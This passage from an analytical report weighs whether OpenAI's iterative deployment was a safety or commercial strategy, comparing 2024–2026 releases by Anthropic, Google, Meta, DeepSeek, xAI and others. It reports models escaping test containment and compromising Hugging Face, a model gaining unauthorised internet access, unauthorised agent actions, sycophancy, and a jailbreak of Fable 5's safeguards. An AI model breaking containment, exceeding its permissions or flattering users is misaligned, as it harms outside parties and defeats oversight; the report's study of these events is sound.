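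An Anthropic executive quoted by Semafor said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

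The new policy did add some duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and it did so in November, when Amodei announced the six-week delay in training its next model. But outsiders can hold a company to a pause only if it has promised one.

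### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic made its most cautious release, Claude Mythos Preview, six weeks after it dropped the promise to pause. It was worried enough to spend 24 hours checking the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. Internal use began on 24 February, the day the new policy took effect. Anthropic then found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without help.

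On 7 April Anthropic announced that only selected partners would get the model, for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. The policy's thresholds cover weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, and Anthropic judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low. Its most important decision to withhold a model was therefore voluntary, which suggests that written thresholds are a poor guide to whether a company will release a model.

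Anthropic's plan for a wider release resembled iterative deployment. As quoted in Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026), the company would test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model and release models as capable as Mythos once the safeguards were good enough. The number of organisations with access grew to about 150, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

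Anthropic released the public version, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved users can get. Classifiers check each request to Fable 5. If a request seems to concern hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

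Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. They found none, though Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to these models, including traffic from business customers, for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests.

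Anthropic's head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the safeguards were deliberately too strict at first and would block fewer harmless requests as testing continued (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). This is a reasonable way to learn from a release, because the early mistakes inconvenience honest users instead of helping attackers. Anthropic has published less about what it learned from the organisations that used Mythos Preview. The evidence for the new safeguards in its launch announcement comes mainly from Anthropic's own tests and those of hired attackers.

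Three days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

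Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said that the flaws were minor and that several weaker models could find them too. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

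Anthropic found and closed a gap in under three weeks because someone outside the company had tested a released product. The episode also shows that a developer can completely withdraw a model that runs on computers it controls. By November, when it released *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic had settled into an arrangement in which anyone can use Fable, and organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

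OpenAI's tiers for vetted defenders work in much the same way, and OpenAI introduced them two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both companies faced the same problem, so they could have arrived at the same answer independently.

### Google's experimental releases

After ChatGPT came out, Google went from releasing AI cautiously to releasing it quickly. Its leaders describe their approach as "bold and responsible". In May 2024, the company published its own Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons.

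Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how the two aims can conflict. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days, but didn't publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until 16 April. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental. She said Google wanted to use a limited release to get feedback and improve the model before the full launch, when it would publish the card.

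This is close to OpenAI's reasoning, and feedback from an early version can improve a later one. But a release that reaches free users isn't very limited, and people need the safety results most while a model is new. The "experimental" label also mattered under Google's own rules. Its framework at the time required company reviewers to accept the case for a dangerous model's safety before "general availability", which an experimental model had not formally reached.

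In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul, which included being open about its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. When it released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published both a model card and a report on the model's severe risks. In 2026 it joined Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft in drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Google has thus become more systematic about safety evidence, but it has not returned to its caution of 2020.

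### Weights that nobody can recall

The Amazon technique also shows the limits of withdrawing a model. The US government could have Fable 5 switched off in an evening, but Anthropic lists Kimi K2.7 among the models that could find the same flaws. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, publishes their weights, so no government can switch off every downloaded copy.

Meta learned early how hard it is to release weights in stages. In February 2023 it offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone had leaked the weights where anyone could download them, and Meta could only ask websites to remove copies.

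Meta then made openness its policy. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models were safer because more people could examine them, and that they kept power from concentrating in a few companies. He also acknowledged that Meta could afford to release its models openly because it didn't make its money by selling access to them.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a different reason in a 2024 interview. He thought secrecy offered only a temporary advantage in a fast-moving technology, and that publishing helped a company attract talented people and earn respect. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model on that basis in January 2025. The accompanying paper contained very little about safety, but the journal version published that September included a fuller safety evaluation.

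Releasing a model's weights serves some aims of OpenAI's iterative deployment well. It shows the public what AI can do, so society can adapt to an open model just as it can to ChatGPT, and it lets outside researchers study the model in ways that an API doesn't allow. If OpenAI had released the weights of GPT-4o's flattering update, though, it could have published a better version but couldn't have replaced the copies on other people's computers.

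A developer of open models has to do most of its safety work before release. Meta accepted this in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, saying it would not release a model that significantly helped someone carry out a catastrophic attack and would stop developing one that uniquely enabled such an attack. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened, and in April 2026 it released a major new model, Muse Spark, without its weights.

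Chinese companies have largely taken over Meta's role in releasing open models. The open models that AISI and Epoch AI tested in 2026, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, came from China. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, so not all of its own releases allow the monitoring that iterative deployment depends on.

### xAI and repeated failures

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build what he called a "maximum truth-seeking AI", and presented its chatbot, Grok, as less restricted than competing chatbots. Grok also posts publicly on Musk's social network X, so its failures spread quickly.

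In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It promised to prevent anyone from changing the prompt without review and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In July, after another change to its instructions, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI said the faulty instructions had been active for 16 hours.

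xAI launched a much stronger model, Grok 4, the following day without a system card, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. Six weeks later, xAI published a model card and a risk framework. The framework required the model to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for forbidden help, a limit that outsiders can at least check.

Around the end of 2025, users found that Grok would edit photographs of real women and children to undress them. xAI restricted the feature to paying customers on 9 January 2026. It blocked such edits of real people several days later, after Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok and regulators elsewhere had opened investigations. Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over xAI in February.

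All these faults came to light because the public was using Grok, and xAI could correct each of them centrally. That is iterative deployment by the loosest definition, but releasing a product exposes faults whether or not the company has a policy of learning from them. Under iterative deployment, each release is also supposed to make the next one safer, and xAI's record gives little sign of that. The safeguards promised in May did not prevent the failure in July, and using image tools to undress people was a well-known abuse long before xAI offered a tool that could do it.

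### Safe Superintelligence reconsiders

The clearest alternative to OpenAI's approach came from Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its former chief scientist, who started Safe Superintelligence with two partners in June 2024. The company planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Sutskever argued that this would protect its research from commercial pressure and the distraction of managing products.

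By November 2025 Sutskever had partly changed his mind. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he now considered it more important to deploy AI gradually and in advance. He argued that people find it hard to imagine a very powerful AI from essays, so developers have to show it to them. He also pointed to aircraft and the Linux operating system, which became safer as people used them and engineers corrected the faults.

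Sutskever expected that visibly powerful AI would make companies more careful and governments more willing to act. He also thought development might take longer than planned, which would make it harder to justify keeping everything private. He was still open to going straight to superintelligence, but said that even then the release would have to be gradual.

Sutskever's change of mind is significant support for OpenAI's view that the public needs to see AI develop, because he had built a company on the opposite plan and had helped remove Altman from OpenAI in 2023. It doesn't settle how often a company should release models or how many people need access. Safe Superintelligence had not released a product when he spoke, so there was no evidence yet of how he would apply his new view.

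### How the releases compare

The table compares one release from each developer. The last column gives the developer's stated rule, which in some cases came after the release.

| Developer and release | First access | Can it withdraw the model? | Published safety evidence | Stated threshold for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview and Fable 5 (2026) | Selected organisations; a public version nine weeks later | Yes; it switched Fable 5 off in June | System cards at launch | Must delay highly capable models only if it leads, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards |
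| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Subscribers and developers, then free users within days | Yes | Model card three weeks later | Reviewers must accept the safeguards before general availability |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (2024) | Anyone who accepted the licence | No | Research paper at launch, including tests for help with attacks | Won't release a model that significantly helps with a catastrophic attack |
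| DeepSeek, R1 (2025) | Anyone | No | Very little at launch; more after eight months | None published with the model |
| xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | Paying subscribers and developers | Yes | Model card six weeks later | Must answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests |
| Safe Superintelligence | No release by November 2025 | Not applicable | None | Originally, everything short of safe superintelligence |

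Altman was right that frequent release had become normal by December 2025. But most of these companies gave their own reasons, such as openness or winning users, and competition would have led them to release often even if OpenAI had never written about iterative deployment. Anthropic's 2026 releases, which began with a decision to keep a model from the public, are better evidence for Altman's claim than anything available when he made it.

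## Was iterative deployment a safety strategy or a commercial one?

Iterative deployment was both a safety strategy and a commercial one. OpenAI's safety and policy staff published its central idea before the company had much revenue, and in 2026 OpenAI held models back even though this delayed sales. But the known reasons for ChatGPT's launch date concern competition and engineering, and several safety staff left the company saying that launches had taken priority over safety work.

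### What each motive would lead to

If safety drove OpenAI's releases, we would expect the company to have accepted delays that cost it money, used what it learned from one release to change the next, and been open about bad news. We would expect a company driven by sales to have timed its launches around those of its rivals, overruled its safety staff when they got in the way, and found safety reasons for its decisions after making them.

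A company can have both motives, and they often lead to the same decision. In its March 2022 lessons, OpenAI wrote that basic safety research had "significant benefits for the commercial utility of AI systems". In its best practices for deploying language models, it advised developers to disclose safety lessons "in order to enable widespread adoption". Blocking spam or training a model to invent fewer facts makes the product both safer and easier to sell, so it is hard to infer OpenAI's motive from these improvements.

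Cases where safety and sales conflict are more informative than cases where they don't, and OpenAI described one in 2022. It expected that more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and align, "foreclosing immediate opportunities for profit". It promised to invest in safety and policy research even when this hurt the commercial value of its models.

Eight people wrote that document, including Miles Brundage, Steven Adler and Jan Leike, who later left OpenAI and criticised it. Helen Toner gave feedback on the document. Their involvement makes it hard to dismiss the doctrine as a marketing invention, whatever the company did with it afterwards.

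### Which came first, the doctrine or the money?

The table compares OpenAI's main early statements about release with its business at the time.

| Date | What OpenAI said about release | Its business at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | It withheld the full GPT-2 because of possible misuse | A non-profit with nothing to sell; it created a profit-making arm the next month |
| June 2020 | An API was safer because OpenAI could adjust access | Its first commercial product; Microsoft had invested $1 billion in 2019 |
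| March 2022 | Deployment had taught it far more about safety than research alone could have | Small revenue from the API |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT was the latest step in its iterative deployment | ChatGPT was free |
| February 2023 | Gradual release would help society adapt and make a sudden takeoff less likely | A paid version of ChatGPT, and a new $10 billion investment from Microsoft |

OpenAI made its argument about learning from deployment before it had large revenues. In December 2022, Reuters reported that the company expected only about $200 million in revenue the following year. But it already had a commercial interest in 2020, since it hoped that selling access would pay for its research. In a later comment to the US government on open model weights, OpenAI quoted its early view that releasing models through an API "feels inherently safer". An API lets a company cut off abusers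 and charge for every request, so the choice fits both a safety motive and a commercial one.

OpenAI's main case for releasing AI to the whole public rests on its arguments about adaptation and sudden jumps. It first set these out in full in February 2023, almost three months after it released ChatGPT. In 2022, it had listed "starting with a small user base" among its safety methods. But it called ChatGPT a step in iterative deployment on launch day, so it did not invent the policy afterward to excuse the launch.

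### Why OpenAI launched ChatGPT when it did

OpenAI wanted to avoid being upstaged, according to the *New York Times* report that Willison summarised. Brockman told Stratechery that he wanted the company's serving systems to be "battle-tested" before GPT-4.

Brockman's account is the closest thing to a reply from OpenAI, but it doesn't support the safety reading either. He described learning from deployment, but he wanted to learn how to keep servers running. The launch announcement asked users to report harmful answers, so OpenAI also had a safety purpose, but a launch in February or a release to a few thousand users would have served it just as well.

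GPT-5.2 is the other main example of a launch timed to a rival. It came out ten days after Altman's "code red", although OpenAI denied that the code red explained the date. Both examples are plausible, but neither is based on a published document from the time.

### What the board knew about ChatGPT

Toner first said publicly in May 2024 that OpenAI's board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. According to Fortune (2024), she told *The TED AI Show* that Altman had made the board's work difficult for years by withholding information.

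Toner repeated the claim under oath two years later, in a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, accused the company and its leaders of betraying its non-profit mission. Toner said in a video deposition that the board had grown used to not being informed, according to the Daily Journal.

Two other former directors supported Toner's account. Tasha McCauley testified that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*). Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her testimony carries less weight. Toner and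 McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman, so they have an interest in justifying that decision, but Toner made her claim long before the trial.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dispute, replied for OpenAI. They said that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had already been available for eight months, and that ChatGPT was a research project whose success nobody could have foreseen, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. This explains why Altman might not have thought the launch worth mentioning, but it doesn't contradict Toner.

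The reply is reasonable, since OpenAI's staff did expect little of ChatGPT and companies don't usually consult their directors about minor products. But it also means that OpenAI's leaders did not treat the most important release in the company's history as a major safety decision. If they had, they would have had good reason to consult the board. The episode is therefore stronger evidence of poor oversight and a casual launch than it is that Altman hid a commercial motive.

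The trial did not settle the matter, since the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. The nine jurors rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, because he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyers had spent much of their cross-examination attacking Altman's credibility, according to Axios (2026, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was an attempt to undermine a competitor (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

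### Did OpenAI overrule its safety staff?

The best-documented case is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, because OpenAI admitted it was wrong to release the update despite its expert testers' doubts.

Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on preparing for AGI, testified at the trial that the company had been a research organisation but had become "more like a product-focused organization". She cited Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Campbell did not think this version was very dangerous, but she objected because she thought OpenAI needed to establish reliable habits before its models became more powerful.

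Questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell conceded that building AGI probably required a lot of money, and that OpenAI's approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than that of Musk's own company, xAI. The first concession supports a common defence of OpenAI, that it has to sell products to pay for its mission. But the need for money does not excuse skipping a review, because a company can sell products and still wait for its own safety board.

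Musk's lawyer Steven Molo also alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that this was true. Schizer testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but his answer isn't evidence that the allegation was true. Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, Piedmont Exedra reported.

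It is unclear whether a dispute over releases led the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023. TechCrunch described the Indian test as one of the warning signs that led to the dismissal. Taylor and Summers, however, cited a review of more than 30,000 documents by an outside law firm, which concluded that the dismissal had nothing to do with the pace of AI development. Toner objected that OpenAI had not published the firm's full findings. McCauley's testimony was mostly about Altman's honesty: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

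### Why Leike, Brundage and Robinson left

Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. The team worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Nolan quotes him. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the company never delivered it. OpenAI dissolved the team after its leaders left. By August 2024, nearly half of the employees who had once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, who was one of them.

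Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". Brockman followed with a statement that he and Altman signed. They defended the company's record and wrote that delaying releases to meet safety standards would be acceptable.

Leike's complaint is strong evidence about how OpenAI used its resources. Computing power is scarce there, and chips that safety researchers don't get can be used to build or run products. The complaint is weaker evidence about individual releases, because Leike's team worked on future systems and did not decide when to launch ChatGPT or GPT-4o.

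Brundage left that October, saying he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. In March 2025 he criticised OpenAI's new account of GPT-2, complaining that the company had begun to use iterative deployment to make caution look foolish. He did not object to iterative deployment itself, and he praised most of the document. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

David Robinson's departure in 2026 is the most relevant to iterative deployment. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He also said that "the time for trial and error is over", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

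Robinson objected mainly to iterative deployment itself, which he described as OpenAI's name for trial and error. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He thought the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. If OpenAI halved the chance of a serious failure with each generation of models, but each failure did three times as much damage, the expected damage would still rise by 50% per generation.

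He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He thought regulation alone would not be enough because researchers still lacked the science to control dangerous autonomous systems, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

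OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". That was true in 2026, but it doesn't answer Robinson's point, because a company that pauses after finding a problem is still working by trial and error.

Robinson's essay counts against the view that the safety argument was only a cover for sales. In his account, OpenAI believed in iterative deployment and followed it, but the policy was still inadequate. He called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

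### Voice Engine and other products OpenAI held back

In March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI had developed the model in late 2022 and used it for the preset voices in its own products. It let a small group of partners clone voices with the speakers' consent, but did not offer cloning to the public, citing the danger of impersonation, particularly in an election year. It also urged banks to stop using voices to verify customers' identities. A year later, it still had not released the tool widely.

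ElevenLabs, a smaller company, had been selling voice cloning since 2023, so OpenAI left customers to a competitor by holding back Voice Engine. A company that cared only about sales would be unlikely to do that. But voice cloning was a minor product for OpenAI, which could still earn money from its preset voices, and a fake recording of a politician would have been very bad publicity. The decision shows that OpenAI would give up some revenue for safety, but not how much.

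Withholding GPT-4 was potentially more expensive. Brockman describes a "six-month delay" between finishing the model and launching it. OpenAI kept to the delay even after ChatGPT had revealed huge demand and alarmed Google. However, the extra work also made GPT-4 more accurate and therefore more attractive to customers. The model was also partly on the market already, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot was running on it from February 2023, about five weeks before OpenAI released it.

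In 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. In August it also slowed work on its most advanced models, a decision Albergotti (2026) discussed in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*. These decisions probably cost far more than withholding Voice Engine, because they affected flagship products during intense competition. But they came after the break-in at Hugging Face, when another incident could have driven away customers and brought stricter regulation, so a company interested mainly in long-term profit might have made the same choices.

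OpenAI can withdraw a product for reasons other than safety. Brockman told Stratechery that the company cancelled its video generator, Sora, because computing power was scarce and other work mattered more. A withheld product supports the view that iterative deployment was a safety strategy only if OpenAI gave a safety reason at the time and the decision fits that reason, as it did with Voice Engine.

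### How open OpenAI was about bad news

OpenAI has published a lot that a company interested only in sales would have kept private. In July 2026, it described unauthorised actions by a model that no customer had used. The News International reported that, by early October, OpenAI had also notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents.

In other cases, OpenAI disclosed less or acted late. It published GPT-4o's system card almost three months after the launch, and its first estimates of mental distress among users two months after the Raine family sued. Months before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT and banned the account, but nobody at the company told the police. Altman apologised to the community in April, according to *Sam Altman Wrote OpenAI’s Principles. The Timing Is Hard to Ignore*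 (Harvey, 2026).

The best evidence of OpenAI's candour is its disclosure of bad news it could have hidden, as in the July account. An apology for an already public failure is consistent with either a safety or a commercial motive, because silence would also damage the company's reputation.

### Did the April 2026 principles justify earlier decisions?

Altman published OpenAI's principles on 26 April 2026, the day after the Tumbler Ridge apology. About three weeks earlier, *The New Yorker* had reported that the Superalignment team received far less computing power than promised, and that an OpenAI spokesperson was unfamiliar with the term "existential safety", which means preventing AI from causing human extinction. Harvey argues that this timing makes the principles hard to take at face value, but considers them useful as a standard for judging the company's later decisions.

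The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* makes more specific criticisms. Under universal prosperity, Altman explained why OpenAI was buying so much computing power on relatively modest revenue, a decision he admitted looked "weird". His case for spreading power emphasised giving people access to AGI but left out a market with many competing developers, so OpenAI could claim to be decentralising power while remaining a central supplier. The principle of adaptability also lets the company change course later.

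This criticism is convincing about the chips and data centres, since OpenAI had already committed to them. It is less convincing about iterative deployment, which the company had defended in writing since 2022. A reason can also be sincere even if it is stated late. A reason that changes while the decision stays the same is stronger evidence of justification after the fact.

OpenAI presented GPT-2 as the opposite of iterative deployment in 2025 and as its origin in 2026, and both accounts made its policy at the time look wise. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Fortune in 2025 that OpenAI seemed to be "offering potential future justifications" for departing from its earlier safety standards. He was worried about decisions OpenAI had yet to make, so what it did later is a better test of his concern than the document. OpenAI withheld more in 2026 than in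 2025, which counts against Trager's prediction so far.

### How the predictions score

| Prediction | Motive it would support | Result | Best evidence for telling the motives apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI accepts costly delays | Safety | Confirmed, most clearly in 2026 | Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra; leaving voice cloning to a competitor |
| Earlier releases shape later ones | Safety | Confirmed | None, because most improvements also help sales |
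| OpenAI is open about bad news | Safety | Mixed | Its account of unauthorised actions by an internal model |
| OpenAI times launches to rivals | Commercial | Plausible for ChatGPT, disputed for GPT-5.2 | Press reports that rely mainly on unnamed sources |
| OpenAI overrules safety staff | Commercial | Confirmed for the GPT-4o update, alleged elsewhere | OpenAI's own account of that update |
| Reasons come after decisions | Commercial | Partly confirmed | The case for wide public release, published after ChatGPT; the changing story of GPT-2 |

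The evidence for a commercial motive is strongest from 2022 to 2025, and the evidence for a safety motive is strongest in 2026. OpenAI's defenders can say that it became stricter as its models became more dangerous, which is how iterative deployment is supposed to work. Critics can argue that it became stricter because a break-in, lawsuits and government attention had made carelessness riskier for the company. The decisions of 2026 don't show which explanation is right, because the pressure on OpenAI grew at the same time as the danger from its models.

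A long delay without outside pressure would be better evidence of a safety motive, and GPT-4 comes closest. No scandal or regulator was forcing OpenAI to wait when it decided in 2022 to keep working on the model. That suggests the company had a real concern for safety at the time, even though Microsoft was using the model before the work was finished.

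## Does the doctrine hold when a model is dangerous before release?

Iterative deployment can't protect people from a model that does serious harm while its developer is still testing it. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during an internal test. OpenAI still wants to advance in steps, but it has since paused some of its training twice and has begun to require written safety arguments before frontier training runs continue.

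### When a company can learn from its failures

Learning from release works under four conditions. The failures must be survivable, somebody must notice them, and the developer must have time to correct them before they do much more damage. The next system must also be similar enough to the last one for the correction to still work.

The table compares the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which largely met these conditions, with OpenAI's strongest models of 2026.

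| Condition | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Strongest models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are survivable | Harm to individual users | Possible damage to many critical systems at once |
| Failures are visible | Complaints within days | Written reasoning reveals less than it used to |
| There is time to correct them | OpenAI began restoring the old version within three days | Agents can act faster than staff can investigate |
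| The next system resembles the last | Another chatbot, open to the same tests | New abilities, longer tasks and changed training methods |

A good record is weak evidence that failures will stay survivable. If each of a company's first 20 releases carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all 20 without one would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Even at a 14% risk per release, it would be about 5%. So the company can't tell from 20 safe releases whether the risk is 1% or one in a million, and it can't collect more examples of catastrophes as it did with spam. The calculation also treats all 20 models as equally dangerous, although the later ones are more capable.

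### Has progress already had breaks?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported iterative deployment for the models of early 2025 but rejected OpenAI's assumption that progress would remain continuous. He listed GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and deep research as plausible past breaks in that continuity. He worried most about changes between models that make existing precautions stop working or leave them unsuited to the new threat.

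Mowshowitz argued that AI was improving exponentially, so a developer that waits for visible harm will respond too late. He also thought safety methods would probably fail at about the same time as failures became more dangerous, because greater capability can cause both. The first clear warning might then be the failure the developer most needed to avoid. He concluded that releasing models in steps is worthwhile only if the developer also uses the releases to learn when to stop.

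His list of past breaks is weaker than the argument. A model can feel like a break to its users even if its test scores rose steadily, and many of OpenAI's safeguards carried over from one model to the next. The best example on the list is o1, because OpenAI trained it in a new way.

OpenAI conceded part of the point in the document Mowshowitz was criticising. It called lessons from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive", and warned against assuming that current methods produce well-behaved systems by default. Its long-running model of July 2026 illustrated the problem, since evaluations designed for shorter tasks had missed the model's unauthorised actions.

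### The exceptions OpenAI allowed

In March 2025, OpenAI expected that the risks of some future model might be unacceptable "even relative to benefits". The company might then test the model securely, deploy it only in constrained settings or to a limited group of trusted users, or release what the model had produced instead of the model itself.

In 2026, OpenAI reserved GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking functions for vetted defenders and announced a geometry result from a model that only OpenAI staff could use at the time.

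All four options start with a model that already exists, and OpenAI did not list postponing the training itself. It intended to reduce the risks until people could have the model's benefits. The company has to test the model before it can decide whom to trust with it, so every option also depends on the model staying contained during testing.

OpenAI also planned to stack its defences, as the aerospace and nuclear industries do, so that an accident would happen only if all of them failed. If three defences each fail independently once in 100 attempts, all three fail together once in a million. But a model that is very good at finding software flaws might defeat all three with the same skill. Their failures would then not be independent, and the three together might protect little better than the strongest one alone.

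### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards to measure their full capability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past their isolation controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The models seriously harmed an outside company while still under evaluation, before any release.

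California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The court has not yet ruled on the allegation. The state is challenging how OpenAI built and tested its models, so a cautious release policy would not rebut the claim.

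The incident also counts against keeping models private until they are safe. A company that releases nothing still has to test what it builds, and may spend years running powerful models that outsiders know nothing about.

A developer also can't avoid the danger by leaving every safeguard on during tests, because it wouldn't find out what the model could do without them. If it lowers the safeguards, it needs containment that the model can't hack its way out of, but it doesn't know how well the model can hack until it has run the test.

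### Which pauses have ended

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. OpenAI told journalists that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also found that Astra might be at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which required a halt under its own framework.

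The following month, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training again, this time for its most capable models.

| What OpenAI paused | When | Has it resumed? |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Right after the July incident | Partly by 18 August, after OpenAI reviewed them one by one |
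| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, before 18 August | Yes |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | On hold on 18 August | Unclear |
| Astra and cybersecurity work that fell short of new security rules | August | Unclear how much is still on hold |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | September | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October |

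OpenAI announced the October restart three weeks later in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes the restart but does not mention the large run OpenAI had paused in August. METR is due to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which may or may not be the paused run.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own containment, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The agents also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, and its developers then released a fix. OpenAI therefore learned something useful to outsiders without releasing a model.

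Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) was sceptical of the industry's talk of "pacing" AI. It noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some releases, and that OpenAI had paused some work, "but neither is stopping". OpenAI's own figures, reported by Fortune (2026), support this. Experiments per researcher reached a record high in mid-August, the same month OpenAI announced the first pause.

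OpenAI could close known security holes in two weeks, but it could hardly solve a general problem with how models behave. The hold on the largest run could matter much more, because OpenAI wanted evidence from smaller runs before proceeding. Outsiders can't tell how much evidence it required without knowing whether or when the run restarted.

### Watching models during training

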